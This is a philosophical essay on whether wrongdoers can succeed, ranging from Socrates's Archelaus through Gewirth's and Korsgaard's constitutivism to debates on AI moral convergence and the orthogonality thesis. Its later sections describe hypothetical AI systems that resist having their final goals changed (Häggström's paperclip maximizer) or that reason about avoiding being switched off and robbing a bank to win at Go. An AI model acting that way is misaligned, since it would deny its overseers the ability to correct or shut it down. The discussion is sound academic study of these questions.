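The argument would have another problem even if everyone did want only what is really good for them. Socrates thinks of the despot as being like a hiker who takes the left fork to reach a village and walks into a bog. The hiker did what he thought best and didn't get what he wanted. But he ended up in the bog by accident, whereas Archelaus was trying to reach the throne.

If Polus's story is true, Archelaus's plan of murdering his rivals almost fully achieved the goal of ruling Macedon. If Socrates is right about injustice, the plan did not achieve the goal of having what was really good for him at all. The success claim is about the agent's own goals, so Socrates has to hold that Archelaus measured his own success by the second goal and that ruling Macedon was only a means to it.

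Some tyrants may indeed fail to get what they really want. Suppose Socrates had convinced Archelaus that the killings had ruined his soul. Archelaus might have said that this was not what he had wanted. He might also have said that he had wanted to be king, and was. In that case, ruling was one of his final goals, and he achieved it. Even if he had given the first answer, he would have stayed on the throne until somebody removed him. What would satisfy a person who understood everything can be very different from what that person is working towards now, and other people are threatened by what he is working towards now. When Alcetas was deciding whether to accept his nephew Archelaus's invitation, he needed to know whether Archelaus tended to succeed in killing the people he wanted dead.

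Socrates and Boethius both admit in passing that wrongdoers sometimes get what they want. Socrates claims that the despot who succeeds is more wretched than the plotter who fails, which makes sense only if the despot did succeed. Two chapters later, according to the summary at the head of Book IV, *Good and Ill Fortune*, Boethius maintains that the wicked are unhappier when they accomplish their desires than when they don't. Both philosophers are mainly concerned with how success affects the wrongdoer's welfare.

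Keller (2004) discusses whether achieving a worthless goal benefits the person who achieves it. His example is the goal of eating a bowlful of gravel. Everyone agrees that a person with this goal is better off overall if it goes unfulfilled, but there are three views about what achieving a goal contributes to welfare:

- It contributes nothing in itself. Achieving a goal is good for someone only if the object of the goal would be good for them anyway. A hedonist, for example, would approve of the goal of living a happy life, because such a life is pleasant, and would see no benefit in the gravel.
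- It contributes something if the goal is a rational or worthwhile one. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, attributes a view of this kind to Thomas Scanlon.
- It always contributes something, even when the goal is irrational, self-destructive or immoral. This is Keller's own view. The gravel-eater is better off in one respect, though the damage to his stomach easily outweighs it.

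People who hold these three views agree that he ate the gravel but disagree about how much good it did him. They could hardly disagree about that if achieving a goal were the same thing as being better off.

People can also fare well without getting what they want. Hedonists hold that welfare depends only on how a life feels from the inside, and *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that this feeling may depend on whether people believe their desires have been fulfilled, even if they are wrong. A madman convinced that he rules Macedon could then be as well off as Archelaus, its actual ruler.

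Socrates's position on Archelaus is closest to the first of Keller's three views, with justice in the place of pleasure. Socrates holds that a throne won by murder is not good for anyone, so getting it did Archelaus no good. On Keller's own view, Archelaus gained at least something by reaching his goal, even though it was immoral. Keller also thinks that an achievement contributes more to a person's welfare the more productive effort went into it, so the trouble Archelaus took over the wine and the carriage would make the throne worth more to him than if he had inherited it. Portmore disagrees and thinks the contribution depends on how much the person sacrificed for the goal. By that measure Archelaus may have gained rather little, since in Polus's story other people bore most of the losses.

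## The argument that acting at all commits an agent to moral norms

Constitutivists start from action instead of desire, and the most ambitious of them think that the norms that come with acting include moral norms. If they are right, morality can bind a tyrant simply because he acts, even if he has no desire for the good, not even a secret one.

Some activities have a built-in standard. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) says that people are playing chess only if they are trying to checkmate their opponent, and that this aim makes some moves correct and others mistakes. Christine Korsgaard uses the example of a house. Houses are for shelter, so a builder who leaves a hole in the roof has built a bad house, whether or not he cares about keeping out the rain. If action also has a built-in aim, people who ignore it act badly by a standard that comes with acting.

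A chess player can stop playing, though, and then the rules of chess no longer apply to him. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, therefore holds that constitutivists have to not only derive the norms of rationality and morality from the features of agency, but also show that agency isn't optional in the way chess is.

### Gewirth's argument

The philosopher Alan Gewirth attempted the derivation in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The steps below shorten an outline by Capps and Pattinson in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, and follow a reconstruction by the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld that Gewirth endorsed. They are in the first person because an agent supposedly has to accept each one about itself.

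1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. So I regard my purpose as good.
3. There are some things that every agent needs in order to act, or to have much chance of succeeding, whatever the purpose.
4. So it is good for my purpose, whatever it is, that I have these things.
5. So I ought to pursue and defend them, unless I am willing to accept damage to my capacity to act.
6. So other agents ought not to deprive me of them against my will, and ought to help me get them when I can't do so alone.
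7. So I have a right to them.
8. I have this right because I am an agent.
9. So all agents have this right.

In step 2, "good" means only that the agent thinks the action worth doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who regards burglary as good in this sense. The things in step 3 are freedom and well-being. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice, so violence, coercion and deception can all take it away. Well-being has three levels. The first is what people need to act at all, such as life and health. The second is what they need to keep the capacities they have, which theft and broken promises can damage. The third is what expands those capacities, such as education and income.

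Gewirth concludes that every agent must accept that all agents have rights, because denying this would contradict what the agent already accepts in seeing itself as an agent. He doesn't conclude outright that all agents have rights. The resulting rule, which he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires people to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own.

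*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes a version of the argument written for a computer proof assistant, whose automated provers helped to find and fix some minor problems. This is some evidence that the logic is sound. But software can only check whether the conclusion follows from the encoded premises, and the main philosophical disputes are about whether an agent has to accept those premises. Critics doubt that needing freedom commits an agent to claiming a right to it, and that claiming a right for oneself commits one to granting it to others.

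### From a need to a right

An ethics handout from Pomona College (2021) presents the inference from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them as a proof by contradiction. If I had no right to them, it would be permissible that I lack them. But I have already accepted that I must have them, so I do have a right to them.

Critics such as Kai Nielsen argue that the meaning of "must" shifts from a need in "I must have freedom" to a duty in "others must not take it". A boxer needs a clear head to win and does all he can to stop his opponent from hitting it, but he doesn't think his opponent has a duty not to hit it.

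Beyleveld rejects this charge in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*. He thinks agents must claim a right to the conditions of their agency because they must oppose interference with those conditions. A Gewirthian could also point out that the boxer agreed to the fight. But two shipwrecked sailors with one plank between them haven't agreed to anything. Each needs the plank to survive and will push the other off if he can, and neither has to think that the other has a duty to give it up. It seems possible to oppose something with all one's strength without thinking that anyone who did it would be wronging one.

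In a reply to commentators, Gewirth describes the right at this stage as prudential and not yet moral, because only the agent's own needs justify it. This makes step 7 easier to accept but also weakens it. The sailor may well think that his need justifies holding on to the plank. But if he adds that the other sailor ought to let go, he has to give a reason that applies to the other sailor, and his own need isn't obviously one.

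Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, tries to fill the gap with an account of prudence. A prudent person knows that her purposes may change, so she wants to protect what she would need for any plan, not only her current one. Bauhn concludes that she will identify with the role of an agent in general, and that recognising the rights of all agents is then not a big step. But identifying with that role may mean only that she wants for herself the things that every agent needs. Someone who buys an umbrella because everybody gets wet in the rain doesn't necessarily want everybody to have one. Bauhn grants that an interest in other people's pursuits could, on its own, stay purely instrumental, so that she would manipulate or coerce them whenever it helped her. To get from there to recognising their rights, he relies on the logical inference from her own right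 to everyone's.

### From my right to everyone's

Gewirth calls his argument for this inference the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency. Suppose Archelaus claims a right to freedom only because he is a king's son. He then has to admit that he would have no such right if he weren't one. But the earlier steps required him to claim the right simply as someone who acts for purposes. He therefore has to say that he has the right because he is an agent. Alcetas is an agent too, so he has the same right.

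Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, uses two agents, Agnes and Brian, to separate two claims. The first, which is uncontroversial, is that if Agnes must hold that she ought to defend her freedom, then Brian must hold that he ought to defend his. Gewirth also needs a second claim, that Agnes must treat Brian's commitment as though it were her own, and Beyleveld admits that this is highly contested. Two goalkeepers in the same match, for example, each ought to keep the ball out of their own net, and for the same reason, but neither ought to defend the other's.

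On a common reading, which Beyleveld attributes to E.J. Bond, Bernard Williams and Korsgaard among others, Gewirth's argument fails because Agnes claims rights on the basis that she needs her own freedom in order to act, and she doesn't need Brian's. Beyleveld replies that these critics have picked the wrong "ought". Agnes ought to defend her freedom only if she is unwilling to accept the damage of losing it, but she has no choice about accepting this principle, because rejecting it would mean misunderstanding what it is to be an agent. Beyleveld thinks the unconditional requirement to accept the principle is the one that extends to other agents.

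In his second argument, Agnes can defend her freedom only if Brian doesn't interfere, so she must hold that he ought not to. But Brian must hold that he ought to defend his own freedom, and it makes no sense to make a demand of him that he could accept only by denying that he is an agent. So Agnes must limit her demands to what is compatible with Brian's freedom.

This would be persuasive if Agnes were trying to reach an agreement with Brian. But it starts by assuming that her need for his cooperation obliges him to cooperate, as step 6 did, and two sailors with one plank have no reason to grant that. Agnes may also get what she needs without making any demand that Brian could accept. Archelaus, for example, needed Alcetas to accept an invitation and drink heavily, which didn't require Alcetas to accept any principle.

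Gewirth's followers have a fallback argument. Capps and Pattinson note that Beyleveld has derived the principle from the first five steps and the assumption that other people deserve equal concern and respect. This argument could work against a government that has signed a human rights treaty, but not against a ruler who sees other people as obstacles.

### Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole. If a craving simply moves his hand towards the bottle, the movement isn't his action. Since people have many conflicting impulses, they become whole by choosing among them on a principle that they regard as their own. That principle has to be general, because someone who gave in to a craving now, with no implications for any similar occasion, would be only a series of impulses.

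So far, Korsgaard has argued only that an agent needs some general principle. To get from this to morality, she follows Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could will as laws for everyone. She also argues that reasons are public, meaning that if something is a reason for one person, others must take it into account. She concludes that an immoral act is defective as an action because it fails to unify the agent, just as a house with a hole in its roof is defective as a house.

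Korsgaard's claim about generality is plausible, since people who reversed their decisions with every new impulse would never finish anything. But "I remove whoever stands between me and the throne" is also a general principle, and a man could organise his whole life around it. To rule it out, Korsgaard needs the claim that reasons are public, so that one person's reasons are also reasons for others. Gewirth's argument is weakest at the same step.

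Other constitutivists make weaker claims. Velleman argues that action aims at intelligibility, so people tend to do what makes sense to them given how they see themselves. In *How We Get Along* (2009) he claims only that this aim favours morality, not that it requires it. People who have to make sense to one another are under some pressure to live in ways they can share. But the pressure may be weak, and someone who sees himself as ruthless will find his ruthlessness intelligible.

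Paul Katsafanas, who draws on Nietzsche, thinks that people who act aim, among other things, to meet and overcome resistance. This gives him a standard for criticising other values, but not a list of moral duties. The standard even gives some support to seizing a throne from rival heirs, though less when the rival is a boy of seven who can't resist much.

### The shmagent

David Enoch attacks the constitutivist strategy while granting that action may have whatever built-in aim constitutivists like. He imagines someone who doesn't care about that aim and who asks, in a speech that Ferrero quotes, "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" This person is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim.

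Enoch compares agency to chess. If the building is about to collapse, a player has no good reason to be playing, so she has no reason to advance her rook even if that is the correct move. Enoch argues that the norms of agency likewise have authority only over people who have a reason to be agents, and that these norms cannot themselves provide that reason.

Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two respects. Agency includes every other activity, since playing chess and giving it up are both things that agents do. And people who consider whether to remain agents are still weighing reasons, which only agents can do. No one can therefore raise Enoch's question from outside agency. A creature truly indifferent to agency might happen to make the same sounds as someone asking the question, but Ferrero thinks it would be no more of a threat than a parrot taught to recite it.

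Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he denies that agency is inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep, and they can do so deliberately by taking a pill. Agents can sensibly ask whether they should escape it, and under the norms of agency they sometimes should. A prisoner, for instance, might be able to protect his secrets from torturers only by making himself unconscious. His reason to do so doesn't undermine those norms, because it gets its authority from them. According to Silverstein, Enoch's question makes sense unless a non-agent is supposed to be asking it. Only beings that can act for reasons have reasons, so someone who is asleep has no reason to wake up.

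Beyleveld has a simpler reply. In his view, an agent is anyone who can voluntarily pursue purposes of any kind. A shmagent whose purposes conflict with the norms still pursues purposes, so he is an agent. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, agrees that it is self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but objects that this reply overlooks shmagents who are considering whether to become agents.

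The outcome of this debate hardly matters for the success claim. If "agent" has a demanding definition, Archelaus may turn out to be a shmagent who can't coherently ask for a reason to be moral, but he wasn't asking for one. If the definition is as loose as Beyleveld's, Archelaus is certainly an agent, but then the moral norms have to come from an argument such as Gewirth's. Enoch and his critics disagree about where the authority of norms comes from, and killing Alcetas has the same result whether it counts as an action or a shmaction.

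### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, has consistent preferences, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Sharon Street, as a Humean constructivist, accepts that such a person would have most reason to torture people. She adds that he would be very unlike any human being we know.

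Street also defends a less alarming character, Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Street's two interpretations of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that he is then effectively at war with himself, since on other days he plots to make sure he will suffer on Tuesday. This disunity could make his plans fail, because when Tuesday comes he will cancel the operation if he can. Caligula doesn't have this problem, because he wants the same thing every day.

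Gewirth would deny that Caligula is coherent. Even a torturer needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so by Gewirth's argument he must claim a right to them and then grant the same right to his victims. Gibbard's example therefore doesn't refute Gewirth, because calling Caligula coherent assumes that Gewirth's argument fails. But the example does show that a constitutivist has to find two contradictory claims that Caligula cannot help accepting. If the inferences from his needs to his rights, and from his rights to other people's, are as doubtful as they seem, Caligula can refuse to make them.

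### What Archelaus would fail to achieve

Even if Gewirth is right that anyone who kills for a throne contradicts himself, it doesn't follow that the killer won't get the throne. Beyleveld himself calls it ridiculous to think that agents can't act irrationally, since people can be under an obligation only if they are able to break it. He adds that people who deny they are agents are still agents. Ferrero also accepts that some agents are defective. Constitutivists have good reason to say this, because if wrongdoers didn't really act, nobody could hold them responsible. But if wrongdoers do act, their acts have ordinary effects, and a murderer whose commitments contradict each other can still kill a drunk victim and take the throne.

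Robert Nozick joked about arguments so powerful that "if the person refuses to accept the conclusion, he dies". Beyleveld quotes this, rightly, as a caricature of Gewirth's argument. But the claim that agents must follow objective values to succeed would need an argument with some similar effect on agents who reject its conclusion.

According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Kornai suggests using Gewirth's principle in a mathematical safety mechanism to ensure that an artificial general intelligence always respects basic human rights. Such a mechanism would be unnecessary if the contradiction involved in violating those rights were enough to stop an agent from doing so.

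Constitutivism doesn't rule out the troublesome goals either, such as doing something forbidden for its own sake or humiliating a blameless colleague for pleasure. Beyleveld's definition of an agent places no limits on purposes. Korsgaard can say that the humiliation is defective as an action, but a defective action is still an action, just as a house with a hole in its roof is still a house, and it can still achieve the agent's goal.

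A constitutivist could reply that the built-in aim of action is one of the agent's own goals. If everyone who acts is trying to become a unified agent, then a tyrant who fails to become one has failed by his own standards. This argument doesn't need to replace his goals with his welfare or with what he would want on reflection. But he could fail to become a unified agent and still achieve other goals. Archelaus, for example, could have become king without unifying himself.

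The first failure might still lead to others. Some kinds of unity help people succeed, since a plotter who forgets his lies or loses his nerve will probably get caught. In Polus's story, however, Archelaus had plenty of this kind of unity. He kept to his plan through the invitation, the wine and the carriage, and he had a story ready for the boy's mother. Korsgaard, whose discussion Ferrero mentions, thinks that some defective agents are committed to their own unity only on certain conditions. If so, perhaps they lose that unity when circumstances turn against them. This would support the weak version of the success claim if wicked people lose their unity under strain more often than decent people do. Psychologists would have to investigate whether that is true, because analysing the concept of action can't settle it.

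Archelaus might have been inconsistent. If he thought that Crataeas had no right to kill him, then by Gewirth's argument he had to grant that he had no right to kill Alcetas. He could have removed that inconsistency by admitting that he had done wrong, while keeping the throne. The admission would not have helped Alcetas, and Archelaus would have needed more than consistency to protect him from Crataeas.

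## The argument that capable agents learn moral truth and act on it

Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to show that wrongdoers contradict themselves. Other moral realists expect that sufficiently capable wrongdoers will change their minds. They argue that if there are moral truths, a mind that is good at finding things out should eventually discover them, and should then stop wanting what it knows to be wrong. The argument would apply equally to a very intelligent human ruler, but people mostly discuss it in connection with artificial intelligence (AI), because anyone who builds a machine more capable than themselves would want to know whether it will act morally.

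### From intelligence to morality

A post on the web forum LessWrong, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, sets out the argument in six steps:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Intelligence tends to cause agents to have true beliefs.
3. So intelligence tends to cause agents to have true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
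5. So superintelligent agents, meaning agents far more intelligent than any human, will probably have final goals that fit their mostly true moral beliefs.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

This is an argument for the conversion claim. It doesn't yet imply that agents with the wrong values fail.

The third step treats morality as one more subject that intelligent agents learn about. But they don't learn every subject at the same rate. An engineer who knows nothing about metal fatigue will find out when a bridge collapses, but she may never notice that she knows nothing about Byzantine tax law. If non-naturalists are right that moral facts cause nothing, moral ignorance is more like ignorance of tax law, because it won't lead to failures that reveal it. One reader of the post also argued that if people's present moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look almost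 arbitrary, so it is hard to predict what an agent that adopted them would do.

The post defends the fourth step in a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, an ideally rational agent who judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to adopt it as a final goal. In the weak version, a sufficiently rational agent who judges something wrong will have some motivation against it, which other motives could outweigh. The post relies on the weak version, though it says this doesn't guarantee that even perfectly rational agents will be moral. Another reader pointed out the large gaps between believing that there is a privileged system in which lying is wrong, believing that lying is wrong, and not lying.

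A third reader objected that the argument goes from premises about tendencies to a conclusion about what is likely. Suppose, for example, that intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral beliefs, and that true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 with good goals. In the simplest model, where intelligence affects goals only through beliefs, the correlation between intelligence and good goals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Intelligence would then account for about 6% of the variation in the goodness of agents' goals. This would be mildly good news about superintelligent agents, but it wouldn't make any particular one likely to be moral.

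### Three requirements

The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses what the argument needs in a reply to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who imagine a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about such machines readily suppose that it could work out that it will lose if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop before it realises that killing everyone would be bad.

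Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a machine may be able to consider an idea without being able to conclude that it is true. For example, greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the machine concludes that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "bad for winning at Go", the claim may be false. If it means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that the claim is true and still not care.

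Häggström thinks that the machine would have to care only if three contested views were all correct:

- *Moral realism.* There is an objectively true morality.
- *Knowability.* Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. Häggström calls this "moral cognitivism", a term that philosophers more often use for the view that moral judgements are beliefs.
- *Internalism.* Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act on it.

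The last of these is much stronger than ordinary motivational internalism, so the philosophers who favoured internalism in the PhilPapers survey did not necessarily endorse this stronger claim.

He is sceptical that all three views are correct, and he describes a mechanism that would keep agents from changing their final goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and somebody asks it whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips would result. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the one it has. It might change its goal if, for example, a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did, because the change would then mean more paperclips.

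The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that another goal was worthier than its narrow one and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a stable final goal of that kind is possible, which the three views together would deny. Many people also seem to lack a fixed final goal, and they do change their aims after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that this may reflect confusion about what they want rather than greater intelligence.

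If all three views were correct, the results might be alarming. Häggström mentions a possibility, discussed by Bostrom, that the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A converted superintelligence would then have reason to rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. People who hope that conversion would make powerful agents safe are therefore assuming that following the true morality would be safe for humans, as well as that such agents would follow it.

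### What the success claim still needs

The conversion claim gives some support to the weak version of the success claim, that forbidden plans do worse on average. Suppose that 50 agents out of 100 are capable, that 90% of the capable ones are moral, and that 50% of the others are. Then 45 of the 70 moral agents are capable, which is 64%, but only 5 of the 30 immoral agents are, which is 17%. If capable agents achieve more of their goals, immoral agents will on average achieve less. (This assumes that the two groups have equally difficult goals. A convert who sets out to end malaria may score lower than a thief who wants a car.)

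However, the five capable immoral agents lose nothing by being immoral. In the same way, people who own yachts probably live longer than people who don't, but a sick man won't recover by buying one. For bad goals themselves to be a handicap, two things must be true:

- Agents with bad goals are ignorant of something, or lack some ability.
- The same ignorance or inability makes them worse at planning, whatever they are trying to achieve.

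The six-step argument supports at most the first. The second is harder to establish because moral ignorance might be very narrow. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes one way this could happen. If moral beliefs are motivating, people may prefer not to acquire beliefs that would lead them to act against their own interests. The essay suggests that this may be why people are reluctant to hear lectures about their duty to give to charity. But someone who avoids such a lecture can still learn about other subjects, such as artillery.

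### Honesty and tolerance in science

The best-known attempt to connect bad values with wider ignorance starts from how science works. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician, argued in *Science and Human Values* (1956) that scientists can't succeed without certain values. No scientist can check everything personally, so scientists have to be able to trust one another's reports. New discoveries often contradict what respected people believe, so a scientific community also has to protect independence and tolerate dissent. Bronowski thought scientists developed these values because their work was impossible without them, not because they were naturally better people.

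The physicist David Deutsch took up this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks all true explanations are connected, so that right values go with true theories about the world and wrong values with false ones. If so, a ruler can keep a wrong value only by defending it with false claims and silencing the people who could show that they are false. Those people might also have corrected his other mistakes, so he ends up worse informed about harvests and weapons too.

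Repression can damage a state's science. Stalin's government backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity and persecuted the geneticists who rejected them, which badly damaged Soviet biology. But the same government tested an atomic bomb in 1949, having given its physicists enough freedom to do the work and obtained American designs through spies. So a state can allow free inquiry in one field while suppressing it in another, and it can learn the truth by deceiving people.

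The values Bronowski describes are mostly about how researchers treat other researchers. A team of chemists who are honest with each other and welcome criticism of their results can still make poison gas. An agent that did all its own research wouldn't need colleagues. It would need to avoid deceiving itself, but it could do that while deceiving everyone else.

Deutsch's idea that errors spread is more plausible for wrongdoers who have to justify themselves. Slave owners, for example, often defended slavery with false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and those beliefs probably led them into other mistakes. But many wrongdoers don't think they are justified. Archelaus didn't need to believe the story he told the boy's mother, or that the boy deserved to die.

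### One ability for improving oneself and choosing goals

Wei Dai, whose first metaethical alternative combines conversion with success, has suggested a closer connection. In a comment on an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, he considers a "philosophical ability", roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise. Perhaps agents need this ability to improve themselves beyond some level of intelligence, and perhaps it also reliably leads them to decide that one particular goal is the right one. Then every agent above that level would have that goal, and agents who kept other goals would be stuck below it.

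If this were true, it would give the success claim the support it needs, because the inability that keeps an agent's goals bad would also limit its power. Dai takes the idea seriously because decision theory, the study of how to choose given one's beliefs and goals, resembles the question of which goals to have, in that both are about what one ought to do. Also, among the minds that people know or can reason about clearly, those that can improve their decision theory through philosophical reflection tend to choose their goals that way too. Humans do both to some extent, while simple programs do neither. Dai adds that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

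Armstrong asked why this ability should lead to a shared goal, and whether anyone would find the idea plausible if it were about "mathematical ability" instead. He granted that some ways of making decisions are worse than others, but denied that this implies a single best system, just as the existence of contradictory axioms in mathematics doesn't imply a single best set of axioms. He also thought that all philosophical progress so far had been about how to pursue a given goal, not which goals to have. Many moral philosophers would dispute this, but the first kind of progress is much easier to demonstrate.

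Another commenter distinguished between arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary goals. A general who believes without evidence that the enemy will come from the north will probably lose. A collector who wants only blue stamps has an arbitrary goal, but giving it up wouldn't get him more blue stamps. An agent with a definite goal therefore has a reason to give up its arbitrary beliefs, but not the goal itself. The commenter added that such an agent could also adopt a better decision theory if it expected to achieve more of its goal that way. Dai thought the new theory would still be worse than the one a philosopher would choose, partly because it would do worse at bargaining with distant agents.

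Dai's better reply was that humans may not have definite goals. They have habits and vaguely worded values, and if evolution nearly always produces creatures like that, philosophy may be their only way to get real goals. This makes conversion more plausible for creatures like us, but it is still unclear why philosophy would lead two people with different habits to the same goals. Dai claimed only that Armstrong was too confident in calling such convergence very unlikely.

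It is also uncertain whether philosophical ability has to keep up with other abilities. In an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of advanced AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If wisdom can lag far behind, an agent can become very powerful before Dai's suggested ability changes its goals. In any case, Archelaus's inability to redesign his own mind didn't hold him back, since his rivals couldn't redesign theirs either.

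### Whether a single goal makes an agent worse at planning

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an agent with one rigid goal would plan badly even for that goal. The number of possible plans grows so quickly with the number of possible events that no physical computer could examine them all. Animals and people avoid this problem because their many separate preferences rule out most options in advance. A dislike of bitter tastes, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before it has learned anything about poison. Heylighen calls these preferences "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting harmful actions before the animal dies from them.

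A paperclip maximizer that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have no such help. Heylighen imagines it trying to list all the obstacles to its plan, including hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. It would never finish, because it would need a strategy for each obstacle and would have to check how the strategies interact. For instance, if it replaced wooden beams with metal ones because of the termites, it would have to deal with rust.

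This is a good argument against an agent that calculates everything from a single goal, but it applies equally to one that tries to calculate what is right from a single moral principle. It also doesn't show that the preferences an agent needs are moral ones. Fear, habit and a liking for simple plans rule out options too, and they are as useful to a murderer as to anyone else. An agent can also use shortcuts without valuing them for their own sake. A chess program ignores most possible moves, but everything it does is still aimed at winning.

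### The orthogonality thesis

The main objection to the conversion claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom (2012) states it with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*. *Superintelligence 9*, a guide to part of Bostrom's later book, lists some qualifications. Very simple agents may be unable to have some goals, and agents whose desires concern their own intelligence might change that intelligence. The thesis also allows for predicting what an intelligent agent will want. Someone who knows what its designers intended, or what its predecessors wanted, may be able to make a good guess.

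In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that just keeping track of them would cripple the agent. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals effectively in a wide range of situations. Under this definition, the thesis implies that agents with terrible goals can be very good at achieving them, which almost directly contradicts the strong version of the success claim.

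Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that, given unlimited computing power, would be about as good as possible at maximising whatever it was set to maximise. He argues that AIXI, given a goal in the real world, could design a more practical agent to pursue it. A commenter pointed out that AIXI as defined maximises a reward signal it receives through its senses, not a feature of the outside world such as the number of paperclips, and that it is hard to modify it to do the latter. Armstrong accepted the correction. This weakens his argument from AIXI, but he has another argument that doesn't depend on it.

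He asks what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. In the online draft, he argues that there would have to be some goal G for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient agent in the real world can have goal G.
2. A being with goal G and any amount of intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
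4. A human society with great resources that was devoted to achieving G itself could never do so.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No course of training by reward could produce an efficient agent with goal G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

The fourth consequence matters most for the success claim, because it is about whether people achieve a goal. Suppose the goal, G, is to wipe out a harmless religious sect. It is very hard to believe that a rich society devoted to this for centuries would be bound to fail, and some societies have wiped out much larger groups.

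The fourth consequence doesn't strictly follow from the first. Armstrong derives it by treating the society as an agent, but a society can achieve something without being efficient at it. An army may take forty years to conquer a province that a better army would have taken in two. So someone can deny the orthogonality thesis by claiming only that bad goals make agents less efficient, without claiming that the society could never succeed. This weaker denial is easier to believe, but it gives up the claim that wrongdoers always fail.

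Armstrong also distinguishes the claim that some goals are impossible from the much stronger claim that all superintelligent agents built by humans would end up with one of a few goals. The stronger claim implies that builders who wanted a goal outside that set would fail to instill it, even if they saw the change coming and did everything they could to prevent it. He also wonders why people who expect builders to fail expect all the failures to lead to the same few goals. Accidents and faulty designs would more naturally produce a wider range of goals than the builders intended. A realist can answer that people who start from different errors converge on the truth, as they do in chemistry. But chemists correct their errors through experiments, and the realist needs to explain what would correct errors in ethics.

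### Goals that don't last

Another commenter on Armstrong's draft thought that human societies are evidence against him, since very few goals would be acceptable to a human society over a long period. Armstrong's fourth consequence assumes a society that remains devoted to G, which may be impossible. The commenter proposed the weaker thesis that an efficient agent can have a bad goal, but only an unstable one. On this thesis, if the agent's values can drift even slightly, they will soon drift to the right ones, so a bad goal won't last unless something keeps it in place.

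This suggestion connects conversion with success better than the six-step argument does. An agent that gives up its goal halfway through usually doesn't achieve it. If a king wants his descendants to persecute a sect forever, and his grandson stops because he sees that it is wrong, the king's goal has failed because it was wrong. But this works only for goals that take longer to achieve than the agent's values take to change. Archelaus had the throne as soon as his rivals were dead, and repenting ten years later would not have undone the murders.

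Agents who foresee the drift also have a reason to prevent it, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer does. The king, for example, can have his grandson taught by fanatics. The commenter still has to explain why values would drift towards the right ones. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes possibilities between the two extremes. Agents who reflect might end up with one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they started, so a cruel agent might drift into a more consistent kind of cruelty.

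### Whether reflection converges

Forethought considers whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, come to understand what is good and be motivated to bring it about. The essay assumes they could get advice from superintelligent AI, which would largely eliminate factual mistakes and simple errors of reasoning. It still finds no strong reason to expect them all to reach the same moral views.

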